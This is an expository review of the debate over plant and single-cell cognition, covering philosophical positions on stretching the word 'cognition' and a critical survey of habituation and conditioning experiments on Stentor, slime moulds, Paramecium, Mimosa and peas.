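In *Connecting Unconventional Cognition to Humans*, Colaço (2023) uses the name "Mere Honorific Conclusion" for the suspicion that calling a system cognitive means only that it is worth investigating. Colaço doubts that any supporter of plant cognition would accept this, but critics often grant that the plants are worth investigating and nothing more. Carel ten Cate, for instance, finds the results intriguing but suspects that people call the plants' responses cognitive mainly because they benefit the plant.

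Colaço suggests that supporters of plant cognition try to show that a broader definition of cognition unifies phenomena or generates new research. Showing only that plants meet the definition won't answer critics who already think it is too broad, because they will treat its application to plants as further proof.

Levin has argued against inventing another word, such as "schmognition", for what cells and plants do, partly because separate words would hinder unification, which means bringing phenomena that had seemed separate under a single theory. Colaço replies that resemblance is not enough for unification, because one model can fit very different things. He says supporters would have to use what they learn from plants and cells to explain something about humans, whom both sides count as cognitive. His main example is memory. Some researchers argue that changes in the synapses between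 neurons cannot account for all of human memory, and that molecules inside the cells also play a part. This is controversial, but if they are right, studying a single cell that stores information in its molecules could help to explain how people remember.

Generativity means leading researchers to phenomena they would otherwise have missed. Colaço proposes pursuing it by treating broad definitions as hypotheses. Lyon, for example, once defined memory as the capacity to retain information for any length of time above zero. A researcher can use this definition to pick out a set of cases, including human ones, and then test whether they have anything else in common, even though a critic can fairly object that it leaves out most of what psychologists study as memory. If the cases have nothing else in common, the definition was a poor guide. Colaço again wants the results to include discoveries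 about humans, and thinks supporters should rethink or abandon the programme if it cannot produce them.

Requiring a discovery in plants to explain something about humans seems too strict. Most critics of plant cognition accept that rats are cognitive, so explaining something about learning in rats should also count. Even then, the claim that a root decides does not yet pass, because it is hard to see what Cahill's result on root growth explains about choice in animals.

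### Concrete abilities instead of a general label

Lee would set the general question aside and ask which of the abilities associated with cognition a plant has, what mechanisms produce them, and how closely these abilities and mechanisms resemble those of animals. He calls this the piecemeal approach and compares it to the study of viruses. Biologists can describe how a virus resembles and differs from a living cell without agreeing on whether it is alive, and settling that question would not give them any of those details. Similarly, even if Adams is right that cognition requires representations and that plants have none, we would still not know whether a pea plant can learn to associate two stimuli.

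One objection is that Lee needs some idea of what makes an ability cognitive, or he has no reason to include learning in plants and leave out photosynthesis. He replies that researchers can begin with the abilities psychologists already study, whether or not those abilities have anything in common. This is good enough for choosing experiments, but the choice of abilities then depends on what psychologists have studied in the past, mostly in humans and other mammals.

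Another objection is that the individual abilities are also disputed. For example, comparative psychologists disagree about what would show that an animal understands causes. In response, Lee proposes breaking such abilities down further and comparing species along several dimensions. He also expects less trouble with simple abilities, since it is clearer what would count as conditioning in a pea than as understanding other minds in a chimpanzee.

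Lee does not want to ban the word "cognition", and thinks its main value may be as a heuristic that prompts researchers to look in plants for things they know from animals. He suggests that it prompted the search for associative learning in peas, and perhaps a recent call to find out whether dopamine has similar roles in learning in mice and plants. But the value of a heuristic depends on what researchers find by using it, and others have struggled to repeat the pea result, while the call about dopamine is a proposal for research.

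Under Lee's approach, a botanist studying velvetleaf would ask which signals carry information about neighbours, where in the plant those signals combine with information about nutrients, and whether anything similar happens in animals. These are good questions, but a botanist could ask all of them without thinking of a root as deciding.

### Psychological words taken literally

Biologists write in peer-reviewed papers that neurons prefer, bacteria communicate and plants decide. In her 2018 book *Pieces of Mind*, Figdor defends Literalism, the view that we should take these words literally, as referring to the same capacities as in humans. She explains in *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)* that this is a claim about what the statements mean, and that they may still be false. She currently limits Literalism to biology, but says that advances in artificial intelligence may change that.

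Figdor (2014), in *On the proper domain of psychological predicates*, uses evidence from linguistics to argue that "decide" and "prefer" are more like "rotate" than "pirouette". A dancer and a planet rotate in the same sense, but a planet can pirouette only metaphorically, because dancing is part of what "pirouette" means. She also points out that science can revise a word's meaning. People talked about gold long before chemists worked out what it was, and then adjusted their concept to fit.

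The rest of Figdor's case comes from mathematical models, which she describes in *2. The Evidence*. Psychologists developed the drift-diffusion model to describe how people choose between two options, such as whether or not a picture contains a face. According to the model, a person accumulates evidence for each answer until the balance reaches a threshold. If the threshold is ten points and a clear picture adds two points a second on average, the decision takes about five seconds. If a blurred picture adds only half a point a second, the decision takes about twenty seconds, and random fluctuations are more likely to push the total toward the wrong answer. People can answer sooner by lowering the threshold, but then they make more mistakes.

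In 2014 DasGupta and colleagues applied the model to fruit flies trained to choose the stronger of two concentrations of an odour. As the model predicts, the flies did worse when the concentrations were closer together. Flies with a mutation in the FoxP gene took longer to reach a similar accuracy. Figdor argues that if the model describes decision-making in people, the simplest explanation of its success with flies is that it describes decision-making in them too. She compares this to the way each of us infers from other people's similar behaviour that they have minds.

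Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a Literalist*, objects that a shared model does not show a shared capacity. Equations developed for liquids also predict the flow of cars, because traffic flow varies with density in a similar way, but nobody concludes that traffic is a liquid. Other models of human decision-making include steps such as retrieving options from memory and choosing a strategy, and researchers have not successfully applied these models to flies. Figdor considers them too closely based on humans, but Drayson answers that psychologists also developed the drift-diffusion model from human decisions.

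Drayson is right that the model's fit alone does not show that flies make decisions. Figdor accepts that if the model fitted a body of water, we would have good scientific reasons to deny that the water was making decisions. Her critics can say that we also have good reasons to deny it of flies, and the argument then depends on those reasons.

It is also unclear which sense of "decide" researchers are extending. Smortchkova, in a review also titled *Pieces of Mind*, points out that the drift-diffusion model already describes human choice very abstractly, so researchers are applying a technical concept to flies, and perhaps not the everyday one. *What do plants and bacteria want?* (2020) argues that most such uses extend older senses of the words, which may refer only to behaviour. A root might therefore literally decide, but in an undemanding sense of the word.

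Figdor replies in *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up* that people who draw this distinction usually treat the non-human capacity as an inferior version of ours, and give no reason that doesn't already take humans as the standard. A mantis shrimp's vision differs from ours without being inferior. This is a good argument against ranking, but it also shows that two capacities can differ without either being inferior, and the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Pieces of Mind* objects that Figdor never considers this possibility.

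Unlike the piecemeal approach, Literalism suggests an experiment that a botanist might not otherwise have thought of. If a root decides in the way the model describes, then when two patches of soil are almost equally rich, it should take longer to commit to one and should choose the poorer one more often. If the results fit the model, they would not answer Drayson's objection, but the botanist would have learned something about roots.

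### The label as a tool

Engineers can use the equations for liquids to predict traffic without deciding what traffic really is, and some researchers take a similar attitude to cognition. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a field called diverse intelligence, in which researchers use experiments to decide how far cognitive concepts apply. They try methods from the behavioural sciences and from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, on cells, tissues and machines to find out where the methods give a practical advantage. Levin, a co-author, defends the same test in his work with Chis-Ciure.

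On this view, a botanist who says that a root decides is betting that treating the plant as a decision-maker will help to predict or control it. The botanist might be right if a model of the plant as choosing between options predicted its growth, in new arrangements of soil and neighbours, better than a model of its hormones and nutrient uptake. The botanist might also be right if the roots could be redirected by changing the information they receive, which could be much easier than altering their genes. Accepting the label would therefore commit the botanist to comparing the two approaches directly on the same plant, and the one based on decisions could do worse.

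The comparison with existing methods is essential, as one of the paper's own examples shows. When Physarum connects pieces of food through a maze or a network of channels, Solé and colleagues model the flow through its tubes as a current through a network of resistors. The cost of the flow in each tube is proportional to

(length ÷ conductivity) × flow²

so a long or narrow tube makes a heavy flow expensive. Tubes that carry a lot of fluid grow more conductive, and the flow settles into short, well-connected routes. Solé and colleagues say that the organism does not compute this solution internally in any representational sense. They still call the combination of slime mould and maze "hybrid cognition", but the predictions come from the physics of circuits. By the standard of practical advantage, the word has not yet earned its place in this example.

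Usefulness also depends on what the user already knows. Someone who has no idea how a thermostat works can predict it quite well by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees, but a heating engineer gains nothing by supposing this. A botanist might likewise find "decides" useful now and drop it after learning more about the hormones, even though the plant has not changed. Chis-Ciure and Levin already allow for the observer's part in such descriptions, so this difficulty does not refute them. But people who ask whether plants are cognitive usually want an answer that does not depend on how much botanists currently know.

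### What stretched terms can hide

Critics also worry that using "cognition" broadly does harm. Florka (2025), in the master's thesis *Do Plants Have Cognition?*, argues that it misdirects research into the biological basis of cognition. Chemical signalling and adaptive growth occur throughout the living world, so researchers who study them as signs of cognition may learn little about what sets cognitive organisms apart. Florka would rather start with clear cases of cognition in humans and other animals, and ask how those abilities evolved and what makes them possible.

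Some plants flower only after a long period of cold, a response botanists call vernalisation, and many defend themselves faster against a second attack by insects or disease than against the first. In both cases the plant retains an effect of the past, so it has memory by Lyon's definition. Rosciglione (2026), in a review of the debate titled *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, objects to grouping the two together as cognitive memory, because a plant can stay in a changed physiological state without having learned anything. Rosciglione accepts "physiological memory" as a description of vernalisation but sees no cognitive implication in it. The review treats the faster defence as compatible with a minimal kind of memory, but not as evidence of cognition by itself.

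A shared word can also make it easy to forget that similar abilities may have separate origins. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims discuss potassium channels, which help neurons signal and also help bacteria signal to one another in biofilms, which are dense communities of cells. Researchers have linked both kinds of signalling to memory, but someone satisfied with the shared name may not ask why the two forms of memory work so differently. Figdor gives this kind of question more weight in a later work, *Individuating Cognitive Characters*, which proposes that researchers should sort cognitive abilities into types the way evolutionary biologists sort other traits.

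But narrow terms can also lead biologists to overlook things. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims compare "cognition" with "development", which many biologists once reserved for multicellular organisms such as animals and plants. Others began to use it for single-celled organisms and for the growth of biofilms, without an agreed definition, and this opened up useful lines of research, including work on how multicellular life began. Similarly, a biologist who refuses on principle to call any change in a single cell "learning" might miss a mechanism that the cell shares with neurons.

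The comparison is encouraging, but the risk remains. Botanists already have well-tested terms for much of what plants do, such as hormonal regulation and electrical signalling. Rosciglione thinks they should prefer these to terms borrowed from neuroscience, such as "plant synapse", wherever the borrowed terms lead to no predictions of their own. Rosciglione is far more cautious about plants than Levin, but this standard is close to the one diverse-intelligence researchers set for themselves.

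### "Intelligence" and "cognition" kept apart

Much of the argument about plants has used "intelligence" and "cognition" interchangeably. Florka denies that plants have cognition but grants them a form of intelligence, which lies in their flexible metabolism and growth. Rosciglione's review also separates the terms. It defines cognition as the process by which an organism integrates information and adjusts its later responses in light of its own state, past and surroundings. Intelligence is narrower, meaning flexible problem-solving when more than one response is available, and neither term implies consciousness.

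Rosciglione concludes that botanists may call plants intelligent in this limited sense, but that calling them cognitive is a stronger and more controversial claim. This does not fit the definitions very well, because Rosciglione also describes intelligence as one form of cognition, which would make anything intelligent already cognitive. The conclusion makes more sense given the stricter conditions Rosciglione sets for attributing cognition in practice. The organism must combine several signals in a way that depends on context, select flexibly among alternative responses, use information from beyond the immediate stimulus, and adjust as a whole in ways that a simple stimulus-response account cannot capture.

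Rosciglione describes root foraging as well-established developmental plasticity, and as a possible case of minimal cognition only if researchers can show that plants select flexibly among responses. Anyone who says that a plant decides should specify the alternatives, the information available to the plant and how its choice is measured, and should test simpler explanations. For velvetleaf, the alternatives are wide and restrained root growth, the information is about neighbours and nutrients, and the measure is how widely the roots spread.

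Simpler explanations still need to be tested. A neighbour takes nutrients out of the soil, so a root might be responding only to the nutrients it meets. To check this, a botanist could grow a plant alone and remove nutrients at the rate a neighbour would take them up. If the plant held its roots back as much as it does beside a neighbour, we would not need to suppose that it combines two kinds of information. If it spread its roots widely, then plants with neighbours must be responding to something else about them, though a fixed rule with two inputs could still explain that. The botanist could then test whether a plant's earlier encounters with neighbours change how it responds to a new one. If they do, the plant would meet the condition on information from beyond the immediate stimulus.

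## Learning experiments on single cells and slime moulds

Jennings used only a jet of water and a glass rod to show that Stentor was neither tired nor numb when it stopped reacting. Later experimenters counted and timed the responses of many more cells, in a second species of Stentor, in Physarum and in Paramecium, a free-swimming ciliate that eats bacteria.

Small details can decide the result of such an experiment. Specialists largely dismissed Jennings's work after Reynierse and Walsh failed to replicate it. But Gershman, Balbi and colleagues point out in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (2021) that Reynierse and Walsh had used the wrong species of Stentor, and that the team that later used the right species replicated Jennings's result.

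### Tests for habituation

*Stentor coeruleus* is a blue-green relative of Jennings's species and, at about a millimetre long, is very large for a single cell. When something taps its dish, it contracts into a ball. It cannot feed while contracted, so it would go hungry if it contracted at every harmless ripple. In 1969 D. C. Wood showed that the cells contract less and less often when gentle taps are repeated. To call this habituation, an experimenter has to rule out fatigue, sensory adaptation and injury.

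The simplest test is to stop the taps and see whether the response comes back after a long enough rest. Recovery rules out lasting injury, but a tired cell or an adapted sense organ would also recover.

Changing the stimulus is more informative. A Stentor that has stopped contracting in response to gentle taps still contracts in response to a hard tap or a flash of light, so it has not lost the ability to contract. Wood also found that the decline in response depended on how many taps a cell had received, not on how many times it had contracted. If fatigue were the cause, the decline should have depended on the number of contractions.

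Sensory adaptation is harder to rule out. A cell that responds to light may still have stopped detecting gentle taps. A response to a hard tap is better evidence against adaptation, though a sensor that had become less sensitive might still detect a hard tap. Wood later argued that the change in Stentor is in the channels that detect touch, so anyone who defines adaptation as a change in the sensor could say that Stentor only adapts. The case for calling it habituation then depends on how long the change lasts and what pattern it follows.

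One such pattern is faster relearning, which psychologists call potentiation. Suppose the person who lives beside the railway goes away for a few months. The first train after their return startles them again, but they get used to the noise in two days instead of a week. Something must have remained from the first time, and fatigue or adaptation that had worn off completely could not explain the faster relearning. However, it is hard to show that the fatigue or adaptation had worn off completely.

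### Slime moulds on bitter bridges

In 2016 Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour tested Physarum with both rest and a change of stimulus. Each slime mould had to cross a bridge of agar jelly to reach food. Some bridges contained harmless amounts of quinine or caffeine, bitter substances that Physarum avoids. The slime moulds crossed these bridges slowly at first, but after several days of daily crossings they were about as quick as slime moulds on plain bridges. After two days without the bitter substance, they were slow again.

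Slime moulds that had got used to quinine still avoided caffeine, and vice versa. This rules out tiredness and a general loss of sensitivity to chemicals. Adaptation in a receptor that detects only quinine would explain part of the result, but the effect lasted from one day's crossing to the next, which is a long time for a receptor to stay adapted.

Vogel and Dussutour then made use of the fact that two slime moulds can fuse into one. They trained more than 2,000 slime moulds to cross bridges covered in salt, another repellent, and let about as many cross plain bridges. Then they fused the slime moulds in pairs. A trained slime mould fused with an untrained one crossed a salty bridge as fast as two trained ones, and much faster than two untrained ones. In groups of three or four, a single trained member was enough. When Vogel and Dussutour separated the partners after an hour, the untrained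 one still avoided salt. When they waited three hours, by which time a vein had formed between the two, the untrained one crossed as if it had been trained.

The trained slime mould may have passed only salt to its untrained partner, rather than teaching it anything. In 2019 Dussutour's group reported that slime moulds take up sodium during training, and that untrained ones behaved like trained ones after being made to absorb it for two hours. The group called the sodium a "circulating memory", and it would satisfy Lyon's broad definition of memory because it retains an effect of the past. But a slime mould that has absorbed salt might find a salty bridge less repellent simply because the bridge differs less from its own insides, which is close to what most people mean by adaptation. The bridge experiments establish that Physarum's response declines, recovers and is specific to one substance,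 but they are weaker evidence that the organism stores information in a form it could use for anything else.

Physarum has not gone much beyond this. Reid sees no convincing sign of associative learning in it so far, according to The Transmitter's *Cognition in brainless organisms is redefining what it means to learn*.

### Two rounds of sixty taps

Wood had found both habituation and potentiation in Stentor, and Rajan and Marshall found potentiation again in 2025. Neither result settled whether the cells had fully recovered before the second round. To answer this, Ramdas and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, reported in *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* (2026).

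They placed 20 to 30 cells at a time in a dish above a small electromagnetic piston, which tapped the dish from below while a camera filmed from above. Each cell received 60 taps, rested, and then received 60 more. The taps came one, two or three minutes apart, and the rest lasted one, two, three or five hours, which made 12 combinations. Testing 100 cells in each combination gave 144,000 responses. People watched the videos and scored each response as a contraction or not. The analysis included only cells that stayed attached to the dish throughout.

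Ramdas and colleagues needed so many responses partly because group averages can be misleading. If ten people in a lecture each fall asleep suddenly, but at different moments, the average alertness of the room declines gradually. The researchers therefore fitted a curve to each cell's chance of contracting. With taps a minute apart, the typical cell had lost half its initial response after 11 taps, and 95 per cent of cells reached that point between the third tap and the 27th. Most cells changed abruptly, though the decline was more gradual when the taps came two or three minutes apart.

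The curves gave a further check on fatigue. If contracting wore the cells out, those that contracted more readily from the start should have stopped after fewer taps. They did not, which agrees with Wood's finding that habituation depends on the taps a cell receives rather than on how often it contracts.

After an hour's rest, the cells that had received a tap every minute began the second round at about 70 per cent of their original response. They then needed 36 per cent fewer taps to fall to half of that new starting level. This looks like potentiation, but the cells had not recovered completely, so a residual effect of the first round might explain the faster decline. Testing this requires working out how many taps the second round would take if the cells had only a single fading memory.

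### The leaky integrator

The standard model of such a memory is the leaky integrator, which J. E. R. Staddon applied to habituation in 1993. It works like a bucket with a hole in the bottom. Each tap pours in some water, the water drains away between taps, and the more there is in the bucket, the less likely the cell is to contract. If x is the level, u(t) is the stimulation at time t, and τ (tau) is a constant that sets how slowly the bucket drains, then

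dx/dt = u(t) − x/τ

The left side is the rate at which the level changes. The first term on the right raises the level whenever there is a tap. The second lowers it all the time, and faster when the bucket is fuller.

Suppose each tap adds one unit and the bucket loses a tenth of its contents every minute, which corresponds to a τ of about nine and a half minutes. With one tap a minute, the level just after each tap is 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and it levels off near 10. The cell's response therefore shrinks and then settles. If the taps stop for an hour, the level falls below 0.02 and the response is almost back to normal. One line of mathematics reproduces both the decline and the recovery. The mechanism is simple enough for electronics, and *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (2026) cites work on an analog circuit for this kind of learning.

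The model is wrong, however, about how quickly Stentor recovers. When taps are three minutes apart, more drains from the bucket between them, and the level never rises above about 3.7. A level of 3.7 takes about 12 minutes to fall to 1, while a level of 10 takes about 22. Cells should therefore recover sooner after widely spaced taps, but Ramdas and colleagues found the opposite. After an hour's rest, cells tapped every minute were back to 70 per cent of their original response, those tapped every two minutes to 47 per cent, and those tapped every three minutes to only 33 per cent.

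Sixty taps take three times as long to deliver at three-minute intervals as at one-minute intervals, so the slower recovery might be due to the longer training instead of the wider spacing. Even so, a single leaky integrator cannot explain the result. It would hold less after 60 widely spaced taps than after 60 frequent ones, however long the training took, and so would recover sooner. Staddon had shown that a chain of leaky integrators, each feeding the next and draining at its own rate, can recover faster after frequent stimulation.

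### A second, slower memory

Two ways of measuring faster learning can give different answers about potentiation. If the cells contract less at the tenth tap of the second round than at the tenth tap of the first, a single leaky integrator can explain it, since it may still hold some of what it accumulated in the first round. Smart and colleagues argued in 2024 that one integrator is enough to produce potentiation, but they didn't define exactly what they meant by faster learning. Ramdas and colleagues think potentiation should mean that the response declines faster from the same starting level.

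By that standard, a single memory cannot produce it. If the level in one bucket determines how likely a cell is to contract, two cells with the same chance of contracting must have the same level. The same taps will then change both in the same way, whatever happened to them earlier. So if we plot how fast the response is falling against how high it is, the first and second rounds should lie on one curve. A cell that had not fully recovered would start partway along the same curve. Ramdas and colleagues call this plot a phase portrait.

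In all 12 combinations, the two rounds followed different curves. Something besides the current level must therefore have differed between them. The simplest addition is a second memory, z, which the first one fills and which drains more slowly:

dx/dt = f(x, z, u)

dz/dt = h(x, z)

The functions f and h stand for whatever rules the cell's chemistry follows. In the first equation, the fast memory x depends on both the taps and the slow memory z. In the second, z depends on x but gets no direct input from the taps. After a rest, x may be close to zero, so the cell contracts as before, while z is still high enough to make x rise faster than it did the first time. The equations don't specify what z consists of. *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) investigates that question with drugs that impair protein synthesis.

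Differences between cells also suggest two memories. If one process controlled both recovery and relearning, cells that recovered well should show less potentiation, but Ramdas and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two. They did find a negative correlation (−0.51) between the number of taps a cell needed in the first round and the ratio of its second-round number to its first, meaning that slower learners tended to improve more. They interpret this as consistent with a slow memory that fills during the first round. This correlation is weaker evidence, because the first-round number is part of both quantities, so a cell whose first number is too high by chance will also seem to have improved a lot.

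The journal *eLife* published the preprint with two reviews. One reviewer's group had also observed potentiation in *Stentor*, but the reviewer had suspected that it was only incomplete recovery, and at first interpreted the new curves the same way. The phase portraits changed the reviewer's mind. The other reviewer praised the data but found the analysis of potentiation hard to follow, and wanted a clearer explanation of how the results led to the conclusions.

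The first reviewer also noticed that one combination, with taps two minutes apart and an hour's rest, had a strange phase portrait although the responses looked ordinary. Ramdas and colleagues replied that the curve they had fitted to the second round had a slightly different shape, with its steepest part at the very beginning. The curve's shape matters because every phase portrait comes from the slope of a fitted curve and not directly from the contractions. A different choice of curve could alter some details, but it is less likely to remove a difference that appears in all 12 combinations. Ramdas and colleagues plan to be more cautious about a further claim, that potentiation fades as the rest gets longer.

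They also propose an experiment that would depend less on curve-fitting. An experimenter could interrupt a series of taps, find a way to restore the cell's response to its original level, and then resume tapping. If the cell has a second memory, it should still habituate faster than it did at first.

Even if the second memory is real, two leaky buckets in a row are a simple mechanism. Cells that are not organisms can also habituate. Daniel Koshland found that PC12 cells, a laboratory line of mammalian cells related to both neurons and hormone-producing cells, secreted less of the transmitter norepinephrine when he stimulated them repeatedly. Anyone who takes habituation as sufficient for cognition would have to count these cells as cognitive too.

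### Gelber's wire

Associative learning is much harder than habituation to demonstrate in a single cell. In 1911 Day and Bentley found that Paramecium turned round faster in a narrow tube with practice, and in 1940 French found that it got faster at escaping from a wider tube by swimming down. Some psychologists concluded that the cells had learned to associate their movements with relief from the walls. But when Hinkle and Wood put Stentor in tubes in 1994, the cells swam downward more and more often even when the exit was at the top.

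The psychologist Beatrice Gelber trained Paramecium while she was a graduate student at Indiana University. She dipped a wire into the culture for 15 seconds at a time, and on every third trial she coated it with bacteria, which Paramecium eats. Then she tested the cells with a clean wire. According to the Marine Biological Laboratory's *The 120-Year-Old Debate*, the wire was platinum and she sterilised it before the test. More cells clung to it than before training, and more than in an untrained group. To check that the cells had not just got used to the wire, she gave another group only the clean wire, and that group showed no such increase.

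Gelber published these results in 1952 and then studied the effect in detail at the University of Chicago. The cells did not approach the wire in the dark. They still responded to it three hours after training if she had spaced out the trials, but not if she had run them close together. Bees and people show the same difference. In later experiments the effect lasted up to 12 hours, long enough for Paramecium to reproduce several times.

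Donald Jensen, another psychologist who worked with Paramecium, thought Gelber's training had changed the water rather than the cells. In his view, bacteria coming off the wire collected around it, and Paramecium gathered there to eat. In 1957 he reported finding many more bacteria near the wire after training than farther away. Gelber replied that she routinely stirred the culture between trials, and that Jensen had used far higher concentrations of bacteria than she had and put them in distilled water instead of culture fluid. Jensen did not think her stirring was enough to disperse the bacteria.

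Soon afterwards Katz and Deterline repeated the experiment and got Gelber's result. But when they stirred the culture vigorously after the last training trial, the cells no longer gathered at the wire. Katz and Deterline concluded that leftover bacteria had attracted the cells. The psychologist James McConnell objected that even a well-trained rat might refuse to run a maze just after being shaken.

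Gershman and colleagues explain the result differently, drawing on work by Robert Rescorla. An animal that hears a bell before food learns little about the bell if food is just as likely to come without it, because the bell then doesn't predict food. Stirring spreads the bacteria through the dish, so the wire no longer indicates where the food is. But animals usually need repeated experience of food without the bell before they stop responding. Katz and Deterline stirred the culture only once before the test, so leftover bacteria explain the result at least as well.

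Gelber's experiments demonstrated conditioning less convincingly than Gershman and colleagues conclude. Neither of her original comparison groups received any bacteria, so the trained cells differed from them in having been fed as well as in having experienced the pairing. Her result in the dark does count against Jensen, since food in the water should attract the cells whether or not they can detect light. But darkness might also change how Paramecium swims or clings. She could have separated the explanations by moving the trained cells into fresh fluid before the test, so that leftover bacteria could not account for any gathering at a clean wire.

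Gelber's critics had a weakness too, because they treated learning in a single cell as implausible before looking at the evidence. When Gelber compared a Paramecium looking for food to a hungry dog, Jensen answered that it was more like an earthworm blundering through soil, but a later commentator pointed out that earthworms can learn. Gershman told The Scientist that some Paramecium biologists still dislike the idea of learning in single cells. Researchers are also still discussing the methods. In November 2026 Matthew Sims and McGivern organised a workshop in Edinburgh on whether experiments designed for animals suit organisms this small, according to McGivernLab's *Events* page.

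In 1979, Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid found better evidence for conditioning in Paramecium when they trained it to avoid a vibration that came with an aversive stimulus. They gave other cells the same two stimuli with no relation between them, and these cells did not learn the response. The learning therefore seems to have depended on how the stimuli were related.

A more recent experiment used amoebae, which normally move toward the cathode in an electric field. In 2021, according to The Transmitter, an international team placed attractive peptides at the anode, and amoebae of three species began to move toward it instead. They continued to do so in a field without peptides. Ken Cheng, who studies animal behaviour and was not on the team, considers this probably the best evidence of learning in single cells, because the amoebae went against their natural tendency. Sensitization also does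 not easily explain the result, because an amoeba that had only become more responsive should have moved more strongly toward the cathode.

### A weak tap before a strong one

Gershman's laboratory has since looked for associative learning in Stentor. Its *Working papers* page lists a preprint by Doan, Theroux, Ramdas and Gershman titled *Associative learning in the protozoan Stentor coeruleus*. The page also lists a paper on a failure to condition planarian flatworms, which have small brains, so the laboratory does not always find conditioning when it tests for it.

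Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* describes Doan and colleagues' experiment on a few dozen Stentor cells in dishes. They gave the cells a weak tap, which made few of them contract, one second before a strong tap. They repeated the pair every 45 seconds, about the time a Stentor takes to extend again. The weak tap was meant to act like Pavlov's bell, and the strong tap like the food. Over the first ten or so pairs, the cells came to contract at the weak tap, but this response gradually weakened as the pairs continued. Gershman told Refractor that the result surprised him because there had been no earlier evidence of associative learning in Stentor.

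Conditioning predicts the rise, but so does sensitization. A strong tap might leave the cell more responsive to everything for the next minute or so, and the next weak tap came only 44 seconds later. If habituation built up more slowly at the same time, it would eventually outweigh the sensitization, and the response would rise and then fall even if the cell had not linked the two taps.

The fall in the response does not show which explanation is right. A response that fades during training is unusual for conditioning, since a dog normally keeps salivating at the bell as long as food follows it. But a Stentor that was getting used to the strong tap might well stop preparing for it.

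To rule out sensitization, an experimenter needs a second group that receives just as many weak and strong taps, but not in pairs. Julia Notar made a similar comparison with brittle stars, which are related to starfish and have neurons but no brain. Every day she turned off the lights over her tanks for half an hour. She fed eight of the animals during each dark period and another eight some hours after the lights came back on. After two weeks, The Transmitter reports, the animals fed in the dark began crawling about soon after the lights went off, while the others mostly stayed hidden.

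The timing is more awkward with Stentor. Experimenters cannot tell whether a contracted cell would have responded to a weak tap, so each cell needs about 45 seconds to recover after a strong one. If the strong tap came midway between weak taps, the cycle would have to last at least 90 seconds, and the paired group would need the same cycle for a fair comparison. The weak tap would then come 45 seconds after the last strong tap in the unpaired group and 89 seconds after it in the paired group. Sensitization that fades with time should therefore affect the unpaired cells more. If the paired cells contracted more at the weak tap, sensitization could not be the reason.

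Refractor's article does not say whether Doan and colleagues ran an unpaired control group. The case for associative learning in Stentor depends on comparison with such a group, because sensitization and habituation would explain the rise and fall the article describes as well as conditioning would.

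## Learning experiments on plants and the attempts to repeat them

Most early attempts to train plants used Mimosa, whose leaves fold within a second or two of a touch. Abramson and Chicas-Mosier (2016), in *Learning in Plants*, explain that comparative psychologists borrowed the designs of these experiments from animal conditioning to find out how widely habituation and conditioning occur. The results were mixed. Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues (2020), in *Debunking a myth*, report that Adelman reviewed experiments mostly from the 1960s and found that nobody had replicated any of the positive results.

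### Mimosa and the repeated drop

Visitors to Kew Gardens have touched the Mimosa plants there so often that the leaves no longer fold, according to Botany One's *What a plant learns*. The plants may have habituated, or the constant handling may have worn them out.

In 2014 Gagliano and colleagues repeatedly dropped potted Mimosa plants a short distance in the laboratory. *Stress memory and its regulation in plants experiencing recurrent drought conditions* (Kambona, Koua and colleagues, 2023) describes how the leaves closed tight at first but stayed open after enough drops. They still closed when the experimenters shook the plant instead. Plants in dim light, which most need open leaves to gather light, were quicker to stop responding than plants in bright light. Some plants still kept their leaves open when dropped again after a month without drops.

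Robert Biegler objected in 2018 that the controls did not rule out exhaustion, a reasonable worry given how Mimosa moves. Vishton and Bartosh (2025), in *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?*, explain that each leaf and leaflet has a small swelling at its base with motor cells on either side. When something disturbs the plant, ions rush across these cells' membranes, water follows, and the change in pressure folds the leaf. The cells have to restore their ions and water before the leaf can fold again. If the drops came faster than the cells could recover, the leaves might have stayed open because they could not close. A partly recovered leaf might still respond to a shake, if the shake was a stronger stimulus than the drop.

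Gagliano, Abramson and Martial Depczynski replied the same year, maintaining that plants learn and remember. The month-long effect is their best evidence against exhaustion, since an exhausted leaf should recover much sooner. But plants also grow and age in a month, so the trained plants should be compared with plants of the same age that were never dropped. The same plant could also show both exhaustion during training and memory a month later.

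Some later writers treat the question as settled. *Plants have two minds as we do*, for example, takes the experiment as proof of long-term memory in plants. A shake no stronger than the drop would be a better test. If leaves stayed open after the drop but closed fully after an equally gentle shake, exhaustion could not explain why they had stayed open.

### Peas in a maze

Peas respond by growing, which may be too slow for an experiment run at the pace used for dogs or rats. In *Learning by Association in Plants*, Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016) therefore spread Pavlov's procedure over several days.

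The experimenters fitted a Y-shaped plastic pipe, about ten centimetres tall, over each of 45 pea seedlings in a dark room. After about three days, a seedling would reach the fork and have to grow into one of the arms. Blue light was the unconditioned stimulus, because pea shoots grow toward it without training. The conditioned stimulus was a breeze from a small fan. In a pilot experiment, all ten seedlings grew toward a light that stayed on one side. In another, seedlings with a light on both sides and a fan on one grew into either arm at random, so the breeze alone did not seem to affect their direction of growth.

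Training consisted of three two-hour sessions a day for three days. In each session the fan ran alone for an hour, the fan and light were on together for half an hour, and the light stayed on alone for the last half hour. The fan and the light were always in the same arm for one group of seedlings and always in opposite arms for the other, so in both groups the breeze indicated where the light would appear. The experimenters kept changing which arm held the light, so a seedling could not do well just by favouring one side.

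On the fourth day, 13 seedlings from each group received the breeze without any light. The experimenters placed the fan so that it predicted light in the arm that had not been lit last. A seedling that had learned the connection should grow into that arm, and one still following the last light should grow into the other. The remaining 19 seedlings were controls and spent the day undisturbed in the dark.

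All 19 controls grew toward the arm where light had last appeared. Among the seedlings exposed to a breeze, 8 of 13 in the same-arm group (62 per cent) and 9 of 13 in the opposite-arm group (69 per cent) grew toward the arm where the fan predicted light. Gagliano and colleagues called this result "the first unequivocal evidence" that plants learn by association. Attraction to moving air would not explain the result, because most seedlings in one group grew toward the fan and most in the other grew away from it.

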